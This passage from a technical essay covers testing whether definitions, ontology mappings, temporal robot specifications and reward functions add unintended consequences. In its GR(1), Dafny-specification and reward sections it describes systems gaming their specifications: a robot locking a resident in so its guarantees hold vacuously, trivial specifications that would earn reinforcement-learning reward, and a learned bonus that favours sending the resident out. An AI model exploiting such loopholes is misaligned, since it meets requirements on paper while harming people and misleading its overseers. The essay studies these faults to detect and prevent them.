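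Carnap also considered a single sentence of the form S → (T ↔ R). It passes the test, because T can take the value of R where S holds and any value elsewhere. But adding a second sentence of this form for the same term can make the definition fail. For example, engineers might write that when the camera is on, the room is tidy exactly when the camera shows a clear floor, and that when the pressure mat is on, the room is tidy exactly when the mat registers no weight. Together, these sentences imply that when both sensors are on, the camera shows a clear floor exactly when the mat registers no weight. This is an empirical claim about the sensors, though the engineers may think they have only added a second way to measure tidiness. A person standing on a clear floor is again a witness, because the camera shows a clear floor while the mat registers weight.

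### Why a single explicit definition passes

The shortcut also shows why a biconditional T ↔ C always passes when C uses only ground terms. Replacing T with true leaves C, and replacing it with false leaves ¬C. Joining these results with "or" gives C ∨ ¬C, which is true in every situation.

*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result for a richer language. If the old axioms don't imply a claim in the old vocabulary, some interpretation satisfies those axioms and makes the claim false. We can make the definition true in that interpretation by letting the new word apply to exactly the objects that satisfy C. The word occurs in neither the old axioms nor the claim, so the axioms still hold and the claim is still false. Adding the definition therefore can't have made the claim provable.

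The proof requires that the word be new and that C not contain it. For example, Tidy ↔ ¬Tidy, where C contains the word, excludes every situation. Giving a second definition to a word that is already defined also adds a constraint. Tidy ↔ Empty and Tidy ↔ ¬Person each pass alone, but together they exclude four of the eight situations.

### Web services and their inputs

The tidy room has a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. Many real vocabularies describe any number of objects and the relations between them. Computer scientists call a set of axioms for such a vocabulary an ontology, a narrower use of the word than de Blanc's. SNOMED CT, a medical ontology, has more than 300,000 named concepts. People often write ontologies in a description logic, a family of languages with concepts (classes of objects) and roles (relations between objects). In the basic language, ALC:

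- C ⊑ D means that every C is a D.
- C ⊓ D means "both C and D", and C ⊔ D means "C or D".
- ∃r.C describes an object with at least one r-relation to a C.
- ∀r.C describes an object whose r-relations all lead to Cs.
- ⊤ covers everything.

Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, in *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (2006), begin with a single axiom, which gives every web service at least one provider, one input and one output:

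webservice ⊑ ∃provider.⊤ ⊓ ∃input.⊤ ⊓ ∃output.⊤

A developer then adds a special kind of service with an integer and an array among its inputs:

mywebservice ⊑ webservice ⊓ ∃input.integer ⊓ ∃input.array

integer ⊑ ¬array

This extension is conservative over the original axiom. We can show this by giving every new word an empty meaning, so that nothing is a mywebservice, an integer or an array. The added axioms then hold whatever the old words mean.

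Next, the developer requires these services to have a user ID as an input too:

mywebservice ⊑ ∃input.user_id

user_id ⊑ ¬array

user_id ⊑ ¬integer

This time the quick check fails. If nothing is a user ID, there can be no mywebservice either. That doesn't settle the matter, because some other meaning of "user ID" might work, but in this case there is a real fault. Ghilardi and colleagues give the witness as a concept:

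mywebservice ⊓ ∀input.(integer ⊔ array)

Before the new axioms were added, a special service could have inputs that were all integers or arrays. The new axioms rule this out because they imply that every mywebservice has an input that is neither an integer nor an array, which is a statement about the old vocabulary.

The developer may well have wanted this, since the change was meant to require another input. The witness shows which services the change affects, so the developer can inspect the applications that use them.

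### How to search for a witness

A program can't go through the possible interpretations one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Ghilardi and colleagues use types instead. They list every expression in the axioms, including the parts of larger expressions, and the negation of each. A type is a selection from this list that contains "C and D" exactly when it contains both C and D, and contains "not C" exactly when it doesn't contain C. There are finitely many types, so they can serve the same purpose as the eight assignments in the tidy room example.

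If the old axioms allow an object of some type and the extended axioms don't, that type is a witness. A witness can also exist when the extended axioms still allow every type the old ones did. For example, none of the earlier web-service axioms contains the expression "all inputs are integers or arrays", so no type records whether it holds. Every type of mywebservice is still allowed because the service could always have one more input, a user ID. The conflict appears only in a description that also covers the objects around the service, such as one saying that the service has an integer input, an array input and no others.

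The algorithm therefore builds trees that describe an object, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Each node has a type and each edge has a role. For each tree, the algorithm keeps a pair (t, U), where t is the type of the root and U is the set of types, formed from the new axioms, that the root could still have after the extension. If U is empty, no object can fit the description after the extension, and the tree gives a witness.

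The algorithm begins with single-node trees, combines them into larger trees, and stops when it finds an empty U or when a round produces no new pair. It always stops, because there are at most 2^|T₁| × 2^(2^|T₂|) pairs, where |T₁| and |T₂| are the sizes of the old and new sets of axioms.

A developer may want to protect only part of the old vocabulary. Ghilardi and colleagues suggest this for ontologies with a core that must stay intact and other parts that may change. The developer chooses which terms to protect, and only witnesses written in those terms count. If the protected terms are "webservice", "provider", "input" and "output", the axioms about user IDs pass, because "mywebservice" can again be given an empty meaning. If the developer adds "mywebservice", "integer" and "array", the axioms fail, because the witness above then contains only protected terms. A screening document's notes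 on which terms may change can be used directly as input to this test.

### What the test costs

A complexity class describes how the time a problem needs can grow with the size of the input. EXPTIME allows time up to 2 to the power of a polynomial in that size, and 2EXPTIME allows time up to 2 to the power of such an exponential. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. In *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, Lutz, Walther and Wolter looked for where the test becomes undecidable.

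| Language | What it can express | Deciding conservativeness |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "some" | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | also "not", "or", "all" | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALCQI | also counting and inverse relations | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALCQIO | also names for single objects | undecidable |
| ALC, strong semantic version | as ALC | undecidable |

The last row concerns the strong version of conservativeness, which requires that every old interpretation can be extended to cover the new word. For ALC, no program can decide this in every case. A tester can still prove a failure by finding an interpretation that can't be extended, or prove a pass with a shortcut, such as showing that the new word can always be given the empty meaning. Botoeva and colleagues note that the problem often becomes decidable when the protected vocabulary contains concepts but no roles.

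These bounds are for the worst case, and small changes take less time to check. Ghilardi and colleagues' algorithm for ALC takes time exponential in the size of the old axioms and doubly exponential only in the size of the new ones, so checking three axioms added to a large ontology is much faster than checking a merger of two large ontologies. This advantage disappears when the tester protects only part of the vocabulary, because that problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even when the extension is a single fixed axiom.

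A witness can also be too long to read. Ghilardi and colleagues construct a family of examples, numbered by n, whose axioms grow only with n². For n = 2, every witness is at least 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) symbols long.

Practical cases can be far easier. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter describe a program that compares versions of a terminology written in a slightly extended form of EL. If the terminology has no circular definitions, the program can find every affected term in polynomial time. They ran it on three versions of SNOMED CT from 2009 and 2010, and a comparison took about 11 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 17 minutes when the program also produced examples of the differences. Across all their experiments, it produced 687,813 examples, most of them short enough for a person to read. The examples averaged six terms each, and the longest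 had 98.

### A pass depends on the language

Suppose somebody adds another axiom about web services, in which A is a new word:

webservice ⊑ ∃input.A ⊓ ∃input.¬A

Every web service now has an input that is A and one that is not A, so it has at least two inputs, whereas the original axiom allowed services with exactly one. The new axiom is still conservative in ALC, because no ALC expression can distinguish one input from two that are alike.

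To prove this, we take any interpretation that satisfies the old axioms and replace every object with two copies. If one object had a relation to another, each copy of the first has that relation to both copies of the second. Every ALC expression in the old vocabulary applies to a copy exactly when it applied to the original object. We then let A apply to only one copy of each object. Every web service had some input, so it now has one that is A and one that is not. The new axiom therefore holds, and every ALC statement in the old vocabulary is true or false as before.

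If the language can express counting, the axiom fails the test, and the witness is a web service with at most one input. The axiom also fails the strong semantic version in any language, because in an interpretation containing such a service, no choice of meaning for A satisfies the axiom.

Botoeva and colleagues give an example of an extension that is conservative in EL but not in ALC. In the old axioms, every human eats something, every plant grows in some area and anything vegetarian is healthy. The extension introduces "food" and adds that every human eats some food, and that food that is a plant is vegetarian. It follows that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. This consequence can be stated in ALC but not in EL, which can't express "eats only plants".

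A report that a definition passed the test should therefore name the test's language as well as its vocabulary. If the household cares how many people are in the room, a test in a language without numbers isn't enough.

The test result also depends on which questions users will ask. Konev and colleagues compared two versions of the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus from December 2003. They found 289 terms whose consequences differed between the versions when queries concerned the properties of a single object, and 1,747 when queries could also link several unknown objects.

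### Mappings that a program wrote

Programs produce learned definitions, and researchers in ontology matching have tested this kind of output at scale. A matching program takes two ontologies and proposes mappings between them, for example that "WellBore" in one means the same as "Borehole" in the other. Each mapping, read as logic, is a partial definition. The conservativity principle requires that the mappings add no new relationship between two concepts from the same ontology.

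Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, give an example from the oil and gas industry. One ontology came from a company database. The other came from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, and it distinguishes a well from a borehole. A matching program proposed two mappings for the database's "exploration wellbore":

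- Every exploration wellbore is an exploration well (confidence 0.6).
- An exploration wellbore is the same thing as an exploration borehole (confidence 0.8).

Together, they imply that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, which the petroleum ontology didn't imply before. Because of this error, engineers who use that ontology to query the database for wells also get exploration wellbores.

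Solimando and colleagues find such errors by assuming that two concepts have no members in common unless the ontology makes one a kind of the other or gives them a shared subconcept. Under this assumption, no well is a borehole, so the mappings imply that no exploration wellbore can exist. Their program then deletes mappings until the contradiction disappears, starting with those that have the lowest confidence. In this example, it deletes the mapping with confidence 0.6.

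They ran this method on the oil and gas ontologies and on standard test sets, most of which had mappings that experts had written or checked. They counted each "the same as" mapping as two, one in each direction.

| Ontologies | Mappings | Violations before | Violations after | Mappings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 102 | 220 | 0 | 40% |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 3,032 | 1,335 | 3 | 16% |
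| Social science thesauri | 6,322 | 42,872 | 40 | 48% |
| Human anatomy (FMA) and NCI | 5,821 | 19,799 | 112 | 37% |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 36,405 | more than 546,181 | more than 1,624 | 44% |

A few thousand mappings can produce tens of thousands of unwanted consequences, since one bad link between general concepts affects everything below them. These figures also understate the problem, because Solimando and colleagues count only new statements of the form "every A is a B", where A and B are single named concepts. A full test would also cover complex descriptions, so finding zero violations by this count doesn't prove that the mappings are conservative.

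Removing almost half of a set of mappings probably discards many correct ones, and Solimando and colleagues call the results of the repair "rather aggressive". They accept this for the oil and gas project, where a wrong query result is worse than a missing one. Other researchers they cite treat a violation as a sign that the original ontology is incomplete, so they add the missing relationship. Either response can be right, because a witness proves that the mappings have added a claim, but someone who knows about boreholes has to decide whether the claim is true.

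Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, found a way to keep more of the mappings. He worked with two vocabularies for British government data, IES and HQDM, and a hand-made list of 13 close matches between them. When he read each match as "the same as", the combined ontology contained no contradiction, so it passed the consistency check that most users run. But 100 classes, including "witness" and "arresting officer", could no longer have any members, and the ontology gained 218 relationships that neither vocabulary contained.

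Rovai's program first tries "every A is a B" instead of deleting the match, and adds the reverse direction only if that causes no damage. For example, HQDM's class "individual" includes activities, but IES's class "entity" excludes events. "Every entity is an individual" is therefore harmless, but the reverse would make an arrest an entity and cause 104 violations. The table compares his result with those of two established matching programs.

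| Mappings between IES and HQDM | Classes newly left empty | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, all read as "the same as" | 100 | 218 |
| LogMap | 87 | 103 |
| LogMapLt | 214 | 112 |
| Hand-made, after the search over directions | 0 | 0 |

Rovai's final version keeps a link for all 13 matches, although one now points to a broader class. He also ran LogMap's own repair tool on the ten hand-made matches between classes. The result also reached zero on both counts, but the tool kept only one direction of each match and lost five safe equivalences. A specification can pass because it implies very little, so a tester should also check how much of the intended definition remains after a repair.

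In HQDM, the target vocabulary, 39 of the 229 classes can't have members even before anyone adds a mapping. Linking an IES class to one of them left 100 IES classes unable to have members. It makes sense to check the ground axioms first, particularly because contradictory axioms imply everything, so any extension of them counts as conservative in the syntactic sense.

Rovai also asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen language model to choose the best match for each of 12 classes from a list. It got 6 right, and a version with extra training on IES got 7. Both models matched "event" in IES with "event" in HQDM, which means an instant with no duration, instead of with "activity", the correct match. LogMap and LogMapLt made the same mistake. Twelve questions to two small models are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do, and Rovai didn't count the violations that the models' choices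 would cause.

Other evaluations of language models on this task have focused on accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) tested several models as a cheaper substitute for the human experts who help produce accurate mappings. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) compares matching programs every year. The main answer key for its 2025 conference task had no conservativity violations (OAEI, *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track*, 2025). Agent-OM, a matcher built on language models, was one of five programs to beat the stronger of two simple baselines. But the score measures agreement with the key, and a program can agree with most of the key and still add one mapping that causes hundreds of violations. Published violation counts for language-model matchers seem to be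 lacking, although existing tools could produce them.

### Definitions that are safe by their form

Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, avoid the search for witnesses by restricting what a user may enter as a definition. Several, including HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, use higher-order logic (HOL). *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, 2021) describes the rules for definitions.

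A user can introduce a constant through a property it should have. The user must supply an existing expression to stand in for the constant and prove that the expression has the property. The system then adds the property as an axiom. For example, a user can introduce the number e as the solution of a differential equation. To introduce a new type, the user must prove that it has at least one member, because types in HOL can't be empty.

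For the household robot, these rules would allow Tidy → Empty, since the user can supply Empty as the expression and the proof is trivial. They would block the two rules the robot learned from photographs. To add either learned rule, the user would need a ground expression t, with proofs of Empty → t and t → ¬Person. Together, those proofs would give Empty → ¬Person, which the ground axioms don't support, so no such t exists. Users can also add axioms without proof, but the guarantee doesn't cover those.

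Isabelle/HOL complicates this because it allows overloading, where one constant can have separate definitions for separate types. For example, "+" has one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. Users can write "+" in other definitions before defining it for every type. A later definition can therefore change the meaning of earlier constants, as Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) explain in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*.

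Definitions can also form a circle. Suppose a user defines d to mean the same as c for numbers, and later defines c for numbers as the opposite of d. Then c for numbers is its own opposite, and the user can prove anything. Two conditions prevent this. No two definitions may cover the same constant at the same type, and following definitions back to the terms they use must always end.

Even when both conditions hold, overloading weakens the guarantee. Without overloading, every interpretation of the old theory can be extended to cover a new definition. With overloading, Gengelbach and colleagues prove only that old symbols can keep their meanings if they don't depend on what the user has just defined. HOL4 checked their proof by machine. This was worthwhile because Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach found two mistakes, both fixable, when they checked an earlier pen-and-paper proof that overloading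 is consistent.

Some words must not be given new meanings. Users can't overload equality, because the basic axioms depend on it, and they can lock other constants, such as "for all". A set of household rules needs similar locks. If somebody adds a nursery rule that stops "person" from including a sleeping baby, every older rule that mentions a person also changes in the nursery, including the one against driving anyone out of the room.

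## Testing requirements on behaviour over time

A definition of "tidy" classifies one situation at a time, but a requirement such as "tidy up while the resident is out" concerns a sequence of situations, some of which the resident controls. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic. They also have to check whether a robot could meet a requirement by interfering with the conditions under which it applies.

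### Requirements with an "if"

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, which presents a language for writing such requirements, define them over an endless sequence of steps:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.

Operators can be combined. GF p means that at every step p is still to come or holds now, so p holds infinitely often.

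The household robot can't tidy an empty flat if nobody ever goes out, so its requirement needs an assumption:

GF Out → GF (Out ∧ Tidying)

An assumption-guarantee requirement states what the robot must do if its environment meets certain conditions. For example, if the resident is out infinitely often, then the robot must infinitely often tidy while the resident is out. Many tools write these requirements in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which assumptions and guarantees can cover the starting state, every step, and what happens infinitely often. In reactive synthesis, a program uses such a specification to construct a controller (this field's term for a policy) that meets the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions. A specification is realizable if such a controller exists.

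Now suppose the robot also controls the lock on the front door. The engineers add the assumption that nobody can go in or out while the door is locked:

G (Locked → (X Out ↔ Out))

The robot can lock the door while the resident is at home and go back to its dock. The resident never goes out again, so GF Out is false and the requirement as a whole is true, even though the robot has tidied nothing.

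Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets hurt, and then injures one in the last few minutes. GR(1) tools block some of these tricks by requiring the system to keep its every-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its every-step assumptions. Suppose a system must grant each request at the next step, and its users keep making requests but never repeat one before it is granted. If the system granted nothing, no further request could arrive, and the assumption that users keep making them would fail. The GR(1) rule prevents this because the system would miss a deadline before any assumption had failed. But if the system only has to grant each request eventually, there is no deadline to miss, and the trick works again, as it does with the locked door.

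Synthesized controllers for real robots can also prevent the environment from meeting the specification's assumptions. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a specification which assumed that the station sensor's reading would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the environment would eventually give a certain response. In some cases the controller stopped the forklift at a station for good, which made the response impossible. Later controllers were too large to inspect by hand, so the engineers wanted an automatic test.

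### Playing the game without the guarantees

A specification is well-separated if the system can't force the environment to break its assumptions. The forklift study credits the idea to Klein and Pnueli, who also proposed a test. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the test in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. It treats synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. The test keeps the assumptions, removes the system's guarantees about the start and about each step, and replaces its infinitely-often guarantee with "false". The system can't satisfy "false", so it can win only by making an assumption fail. An ordinary synthesis program can check whether the system can win.

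In the locked-door game, the robot wins from any state in which the resident is at home. If the resident starts outside and never comes back, GF Out holds and the robot loses. The test therefore reports that the fault is reachable but not inevitable.

The test can also rerun the game on smaller sets of assumptions to find a core, a minimal set that is enough to produce the fault. Here the core contains both assumptions. If the resident could walk through a locked door, the robot couldn't keep anyone in. If the resident didn't have to go out, locking the door would break no assumption. An assumption about the doorbell would not be in the core.

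Adding a guarantee that the robot never locks the door while the resident is at home would prevent the trick, but the test ignores guarantees and would still report the fault. Weakening the assumption to GF (Out ∨ Locked) also prevents the trick, and it passes the test. Locking the door now makes the assumption true, so the robot still has to tidy while the resident is out, and it can't do that if it keeps the resident in.

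In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) implemented the test and the search for cores and ran both on 79 specifications. They concluded that the fault is common and that their tools find it and its causes efficiently.

### A robot that stops trying

Conner and colleagues studied specifications that a tool generates from a list of a robot's capabilities. In one simulated task, a robot has to fetch butter and bread and put them on a dining table. Any move can fail, and if every move did, the robot could never deliver anything. One way round this is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Conner and colleagues tried two forms of this assumption. The simpler one is

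GF (Move → X Done)

The assumption holds if, infinitely often, the robot either isn't attempting a move or completes one at the next step. But the robot has to log each failure before it tries again, and it isn't attempting a move while it writes to the log. The assumption therefore holds even if every move fails, so no controller can guarantee delivery.

The natural repair is a memory flag, Pending, which turns on when a move begins and stays on until a move succeeds:

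GF (Pending → X Done)

Pauses for logging no longer satisfy the assumption, and the specification becomes realizable. But the robot controls whether it retries. If it does not retry after a failure, Pending stays on forever and Done never occurs. The assumption is then false, so the specification no longer requires the robot to deliver anything.

The synthesized controllers contained this fault. In one, the robot can enter a loop of three states in which it keeps trying to put an item down and never moves again. Conner and colleagues checked 44 controllers for this task, made with two encodings of the specification and 22 variable orderings, and all of them had a reachable region from which the robot could never finish. In a separate trial, they added a guarantee that the robot would keep retrying. The controller's transitions did not change, because the robot doesn't have to meet the new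 guarantee either when an assumption is false.

Conner and colleagues recommend a formulation that drops the assumption and weakens the guarantee, so that the robot must, infinitely often, either reach its goal or have an attempt fail. A robot that stops trying violates this requirement, but one whose attempts keep failing forever can satisfy it without ever reaching the goal. None of the controllers made this way had a region from which the goal was unreachable.

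A failed well-separation test doesn't always mean the controller is bad. The specifications for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle both failed, but the controllers synthesized from them could still reach their goals.

The wording of an assumption can also cause a false alarm. The delivery specification assumed that the robot never carries two items at once. The robot's guarantees forbid it to grab an item while carrying another, but the test ignores guarantees, so it included cases where the robot grabs twice. Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to apply to the next step instead of the current one. Because the starting conditions already ruled out carrying two items, both versions allow the same sequences of events. In all seven paired trials, the new wording removed this false alarm and left the controllers unchanged. Five of the specifications became well-separated,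 while the two with the Pending fault still failed. It makes sense to read the core before deciding what to repair.

The test is usually fast. It took less than a millisecond for the coffee machine, but for a larger, hand-written delivery specification it hadn't finished after 12 hours, although deciding realizability had taken only about 65 minutes. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) proposes heuristics that detect the fault faster, and *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking and Related Algorithms* (2025) adds more.

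### Repairing the specification or constraining the controller

Engineers can restrict which controllers the synthesis program may return, instead of repairing the specification. Gorenstein and colleagues synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent an assumption from being satisfied, even when the specification would allow them to.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2018) requires controllers to be non-conflicting, which means that whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its infinitely-often assumptions.

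In the example, two robots share a small maze. Each has to keep visiting two corners, and both must go through the same narrow middle passage. The controller for one robot may assume that the other keeps reaching its corners. The standard synthesis program returned a controller that moves its robot onto one of the other robot's corners, or into the middle passage, and leaves it there forever. A non-conflicting controller makes its robot wait for the other to pass before taking its turn.

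The standard method finds the states from which the system can win using three nested fixed points, which are loops that recompute a set of states until it stops changing. The outer loop checks that the robot can keep returning to its goals, the middle loop checks that it can get closer to the next one, and the inner loop lets it wait while the other robot hasn't reached its corner. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop, which lets the robot wait only where the other robot still has a route to that corner. The worst-case number of symbolic steps, which handle whole sets of states at once, still grows with the square of the number of states. In practice, the new method was slower and produced much larger controllers.

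| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard method | Non-conflicting method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 9 states, under 1 s | 45 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 33 states, under 1 s | 1,400 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 63 states, 21 s | 5,798 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 396 states, under 1 s | 14,258 states, 32 s |

In this table, every controller from the standard method blocks the other robot. This explains much of the difference in size, because a controller needs few states to park its robot. Majumdar and colleagues also let the other robot move two steps at a time and jump over the controlled robot, so that the controlled robot could no longer block it. The standard controller for the 3 × 20 maze then grew to 3,925 states, compared with 5,999 for the non-conflicting controller.

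A non-conflicting controller leaves the environment some way to satisfy its assumptions, but the environment may not be able to use it. In the maze, the other robot might have to go back and recharge before it can reach the corner that is currently free. Some specifications also have no non-conflicting controller.

The well-separation test is the better first check when screening a specification, because it covers every controller that a program might produce and identifies the assumptions to reconsider. If engineers only constrain the controller, the fault remains in the specification, and another synthesis program may exploit it. But when the robot can't do its job without some power over the assumptions, a non-conflicting or kind controller is a sensible safeguard.

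Neither remedy helps when the environment breaks an assumption by itself. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. When the 101st arrives, a controller that only has to satisfy the "if" statement may stop serving planes altogether. The remedies also don't supply missing guarantees. Maoz and Ringert's forklift once destroyed its lifting mechanism by trying to lift cargo when it had already lifted some. The specification hadn't ruled this out, so they added a guarantee that did.

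### Parts that make no difference

A requirement can also have the opposite fault and demand too little. Suppose the robot must stop some time after the smoke alarm sounds:

G (Alarm → F Stopped)

A model checker is a program that tests a requirement against every possible run of a design. The robot's design may pass this test only because nobody connected the alarm, so it never sounds. The requirement then holds vacuously, meaning that some part of it has no effect on the result.

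We can test for this by replacing a part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy, and running the check again. Replacing F Stopped with "false" leaves G ¬Alarm, which means the alarm never sounds. If the design still passes, the part about stopping makes no difference. Replacing Alarm with "true" leaves GF Stopped. A robot that stops every hour to recharge passes this too, so it meets the original requirement without reacting to the alarm.

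Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2001) report in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

The same test detects the robot that locks the door. Replacing its guarantee with "false" leaves GF Out → false, which means that from some point on the resident is never out. The robot still satisfies this formula, so its guarantee makes no difference. The well-separation test makes the same replacement before there is a design, to check whether any controller could satisfy the resulting formula. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) also notes that a system can satisfy a specification vacuously if it can falsify the assumptions.

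Some requirements are vacuous whatever the design. Suppose the robot must never move at night, must never vacuum at night, and has to move to vacuum. The rule about vacuuming at night is then redundant. A program can check this by searching for a sequence of events that satisfies the other rules and breaks this one. If there is none, the rule is inherently vacuous.

Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, developed tests for vacuity in assumptions and guarantees, and a way to find the parts of the specification that cause it. They found that vacuity was common in published benchmarks, and that removing the vacuous parts sometimes made synthesis much faster. A redundant rule may be harmless, but it is worth asking its author what it was supposed to add.

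### How close these tests come to conservativeness

Non-conflictingness resembles the strong semantic version of conservativeness, with finite histories in place of interpretations and continuations in place of expansions. A history with no continuation that satisfies the assumptions is a witness that the property fails. An example is a history that ends with the robot locking the door while the resident is inside.

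Unlike conservativeness, well-separation depends on who controls each variable. If the resident controls the lock, the same formulas pass, because the resident can unlock the door and leave.

Well-separation also protects much less than conservativeness does. A conservative definition excludes no situation that the ground vocabulary can describe, whereas a well-separated specification protects only the environment's ability to satisfy the listed assumptions. Under the repaired requirement, the robot can wait until the resident goes out, lock the door and tidy the flat forever, and both assumptions and the guarantee still hold. The test would detect this problem only if the specification also assumed that the resident comes home now and then. Limits on a robot's effects on its surroundings have to come from something other than well-separation.

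Tests for inherent vacuity and conservativeness check almost the same thing, which is whether an addition rules out anything that was possible before. A definition shouldn't rule anything out, but a requirement should, since it otherwise has no purpose.

### Specifications written by a model

Language models now write specifications for existing programs, and these can be vacuous too. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification of a method (a callable piece of a program) has "requires" clauses about its inputs and "ensures" clauses about its outputs, which together form an assumption-guarantee requirement for a single call. The method can't make the assumption false, because its input is fixed before it runs. But whoever writes the specification can choose an assumption that no input satisfies, such as "requires false", and then any guarantee passes verification.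 They can also write "ensures true", a guarantee that every output satisfies.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write better Dafny specifications. A specification earns 0.05 if it can be extracted from the model's answer, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny can verify it, and up to 0.50 more depending on how many wrong outputs it rejects. Under these rules alone, an empty specification would earn 0.50 and a serious attempt that failed verification only 0.20. *SpecRL* therefore gives zero to trivial conditions such as "ensures true" and "requires false", and to any answer that changes the program or contains an "assume" statement, which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof.

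They produce the wrong outputs by running each method on sample inputs and having a language model alter the results. For example, a method that returns the largest element of a list gives 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and −1 for an empty list. The altered results are 14, 100 and 3 for the first list and 99 for the empty one. One specification covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects only the 3. If it also requires the result to come from the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too, but it does not reject 99 because it does not cover empty lists.

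Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs it hadn't trained on. The table shows results with eight attempts per program. The reference-based method gives the same credit for extraction, compiling and verification, but replaces the score for rejected outputs with an all-or-nothing reward for implying a specification already in the dataset.

| Model | Programs with a verified specification | Wrong outputs rejected |
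|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1, without this training | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Despite the gains, the specifications still accepted most wrong outputs. One example shows why the reference-based reward did worse. A method searches a list for a name and reports whether the name is there. The reference specification requires only that if the method reports a match, there is one. Like Tidy → Empty, this condition is one-directional, so a method that always answers "not found" satisfies it. The reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model with the reference-based reward added the reverse condition, but only for the first item in the list. Its specification earned full reward and rejected five. SpecRL's specification required the method to report a match exactly when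 there is one, and rejected all eight.

Verification is just as necessary. When Huang and colleagues left it out of the reward for a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs rejected in a single attempt rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A specification can easily reject wrong outputs if it may also reject correct ones, as "ensures false" would by rejecting everything. Verification catches specifications that exclude something the program does, while testing against wrong outputs catches those that exclude too little.

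However, both checks compare the specification with the program, not with the program's intended behaviour. If a method meant to find the largest element returned the smallest by mistake, a specification with a perfect score would describe finding the smallest.

Similar precautions apply when a program writes temporal requirements. The riskiest case is a program that adds assumptions to make an unrealizable specification realizable. If it added the assumption that the robot eventually leaves its dock, the robot could satisfy the specification by staying there, which would make the assumption false. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* rules out such additions by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats a specification as a set of separate assumptions and guarantees,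 which are easier to change one at a time. As with logical definitions, a tester should recheck the whole set after each change.

A program that infers temporal formulas from demonstrations can also learn a vacuous one. If the smoke alarm never sounds in the recordings, G (Alarm → F Stopped) fits them all, but so does G (Alarm → G ¬Stopped), which means the robot never stops once the alarm sounds. Replacing the part after the arrow with "false" reveals the problem, because both formulas still fit. The remedy is to record a demonstration in which the alarm sounds.

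## Testing a reward function against the ranking it should preserve

A temporal requirement separates behaviour that satisfies it from behaviour that doesn't, while a reward function ranks all policies by their expected discounted total reward, J. If a reward expresses the intended concept exactly, the analogue of conservativeness is that any addition to it should leave this ranking unchanged. A witness against the addition is a pair of policies whose order it reverses.

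### A bonus for an empty room

Say the household robot earns 1 for every step on which the room is tidy, with γ = 0.9 and steps numbered from 0. A resident is reading in the room. Policy A tidies around the resident, and the room is tidy from step 3 onwards. Policy B first gets the resident to leave, so nobody is in the room from step 2, and the room is tidy from step 5. A reward of 1 on every step from n onwards is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ) in total, which gives:

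- Policy A: 0.9³/0.1 = 7.29
- Policy B: 0.9⁵/0.1 = 5.90

Now suppose the engineers learned the reward from examples in which tidy rooms were usually empty, and the learned reward adds 0.3 for every step with nobody in the room. Policy A never gets this bonus, but Policy B gets it from step 2 onward, which raises its total by 0.3 × 0.9²/0.1 = 2.43 to 8.33. Policy B now ranks above Policy A, so training on the learned reward would encourage an agent to send the resident out.

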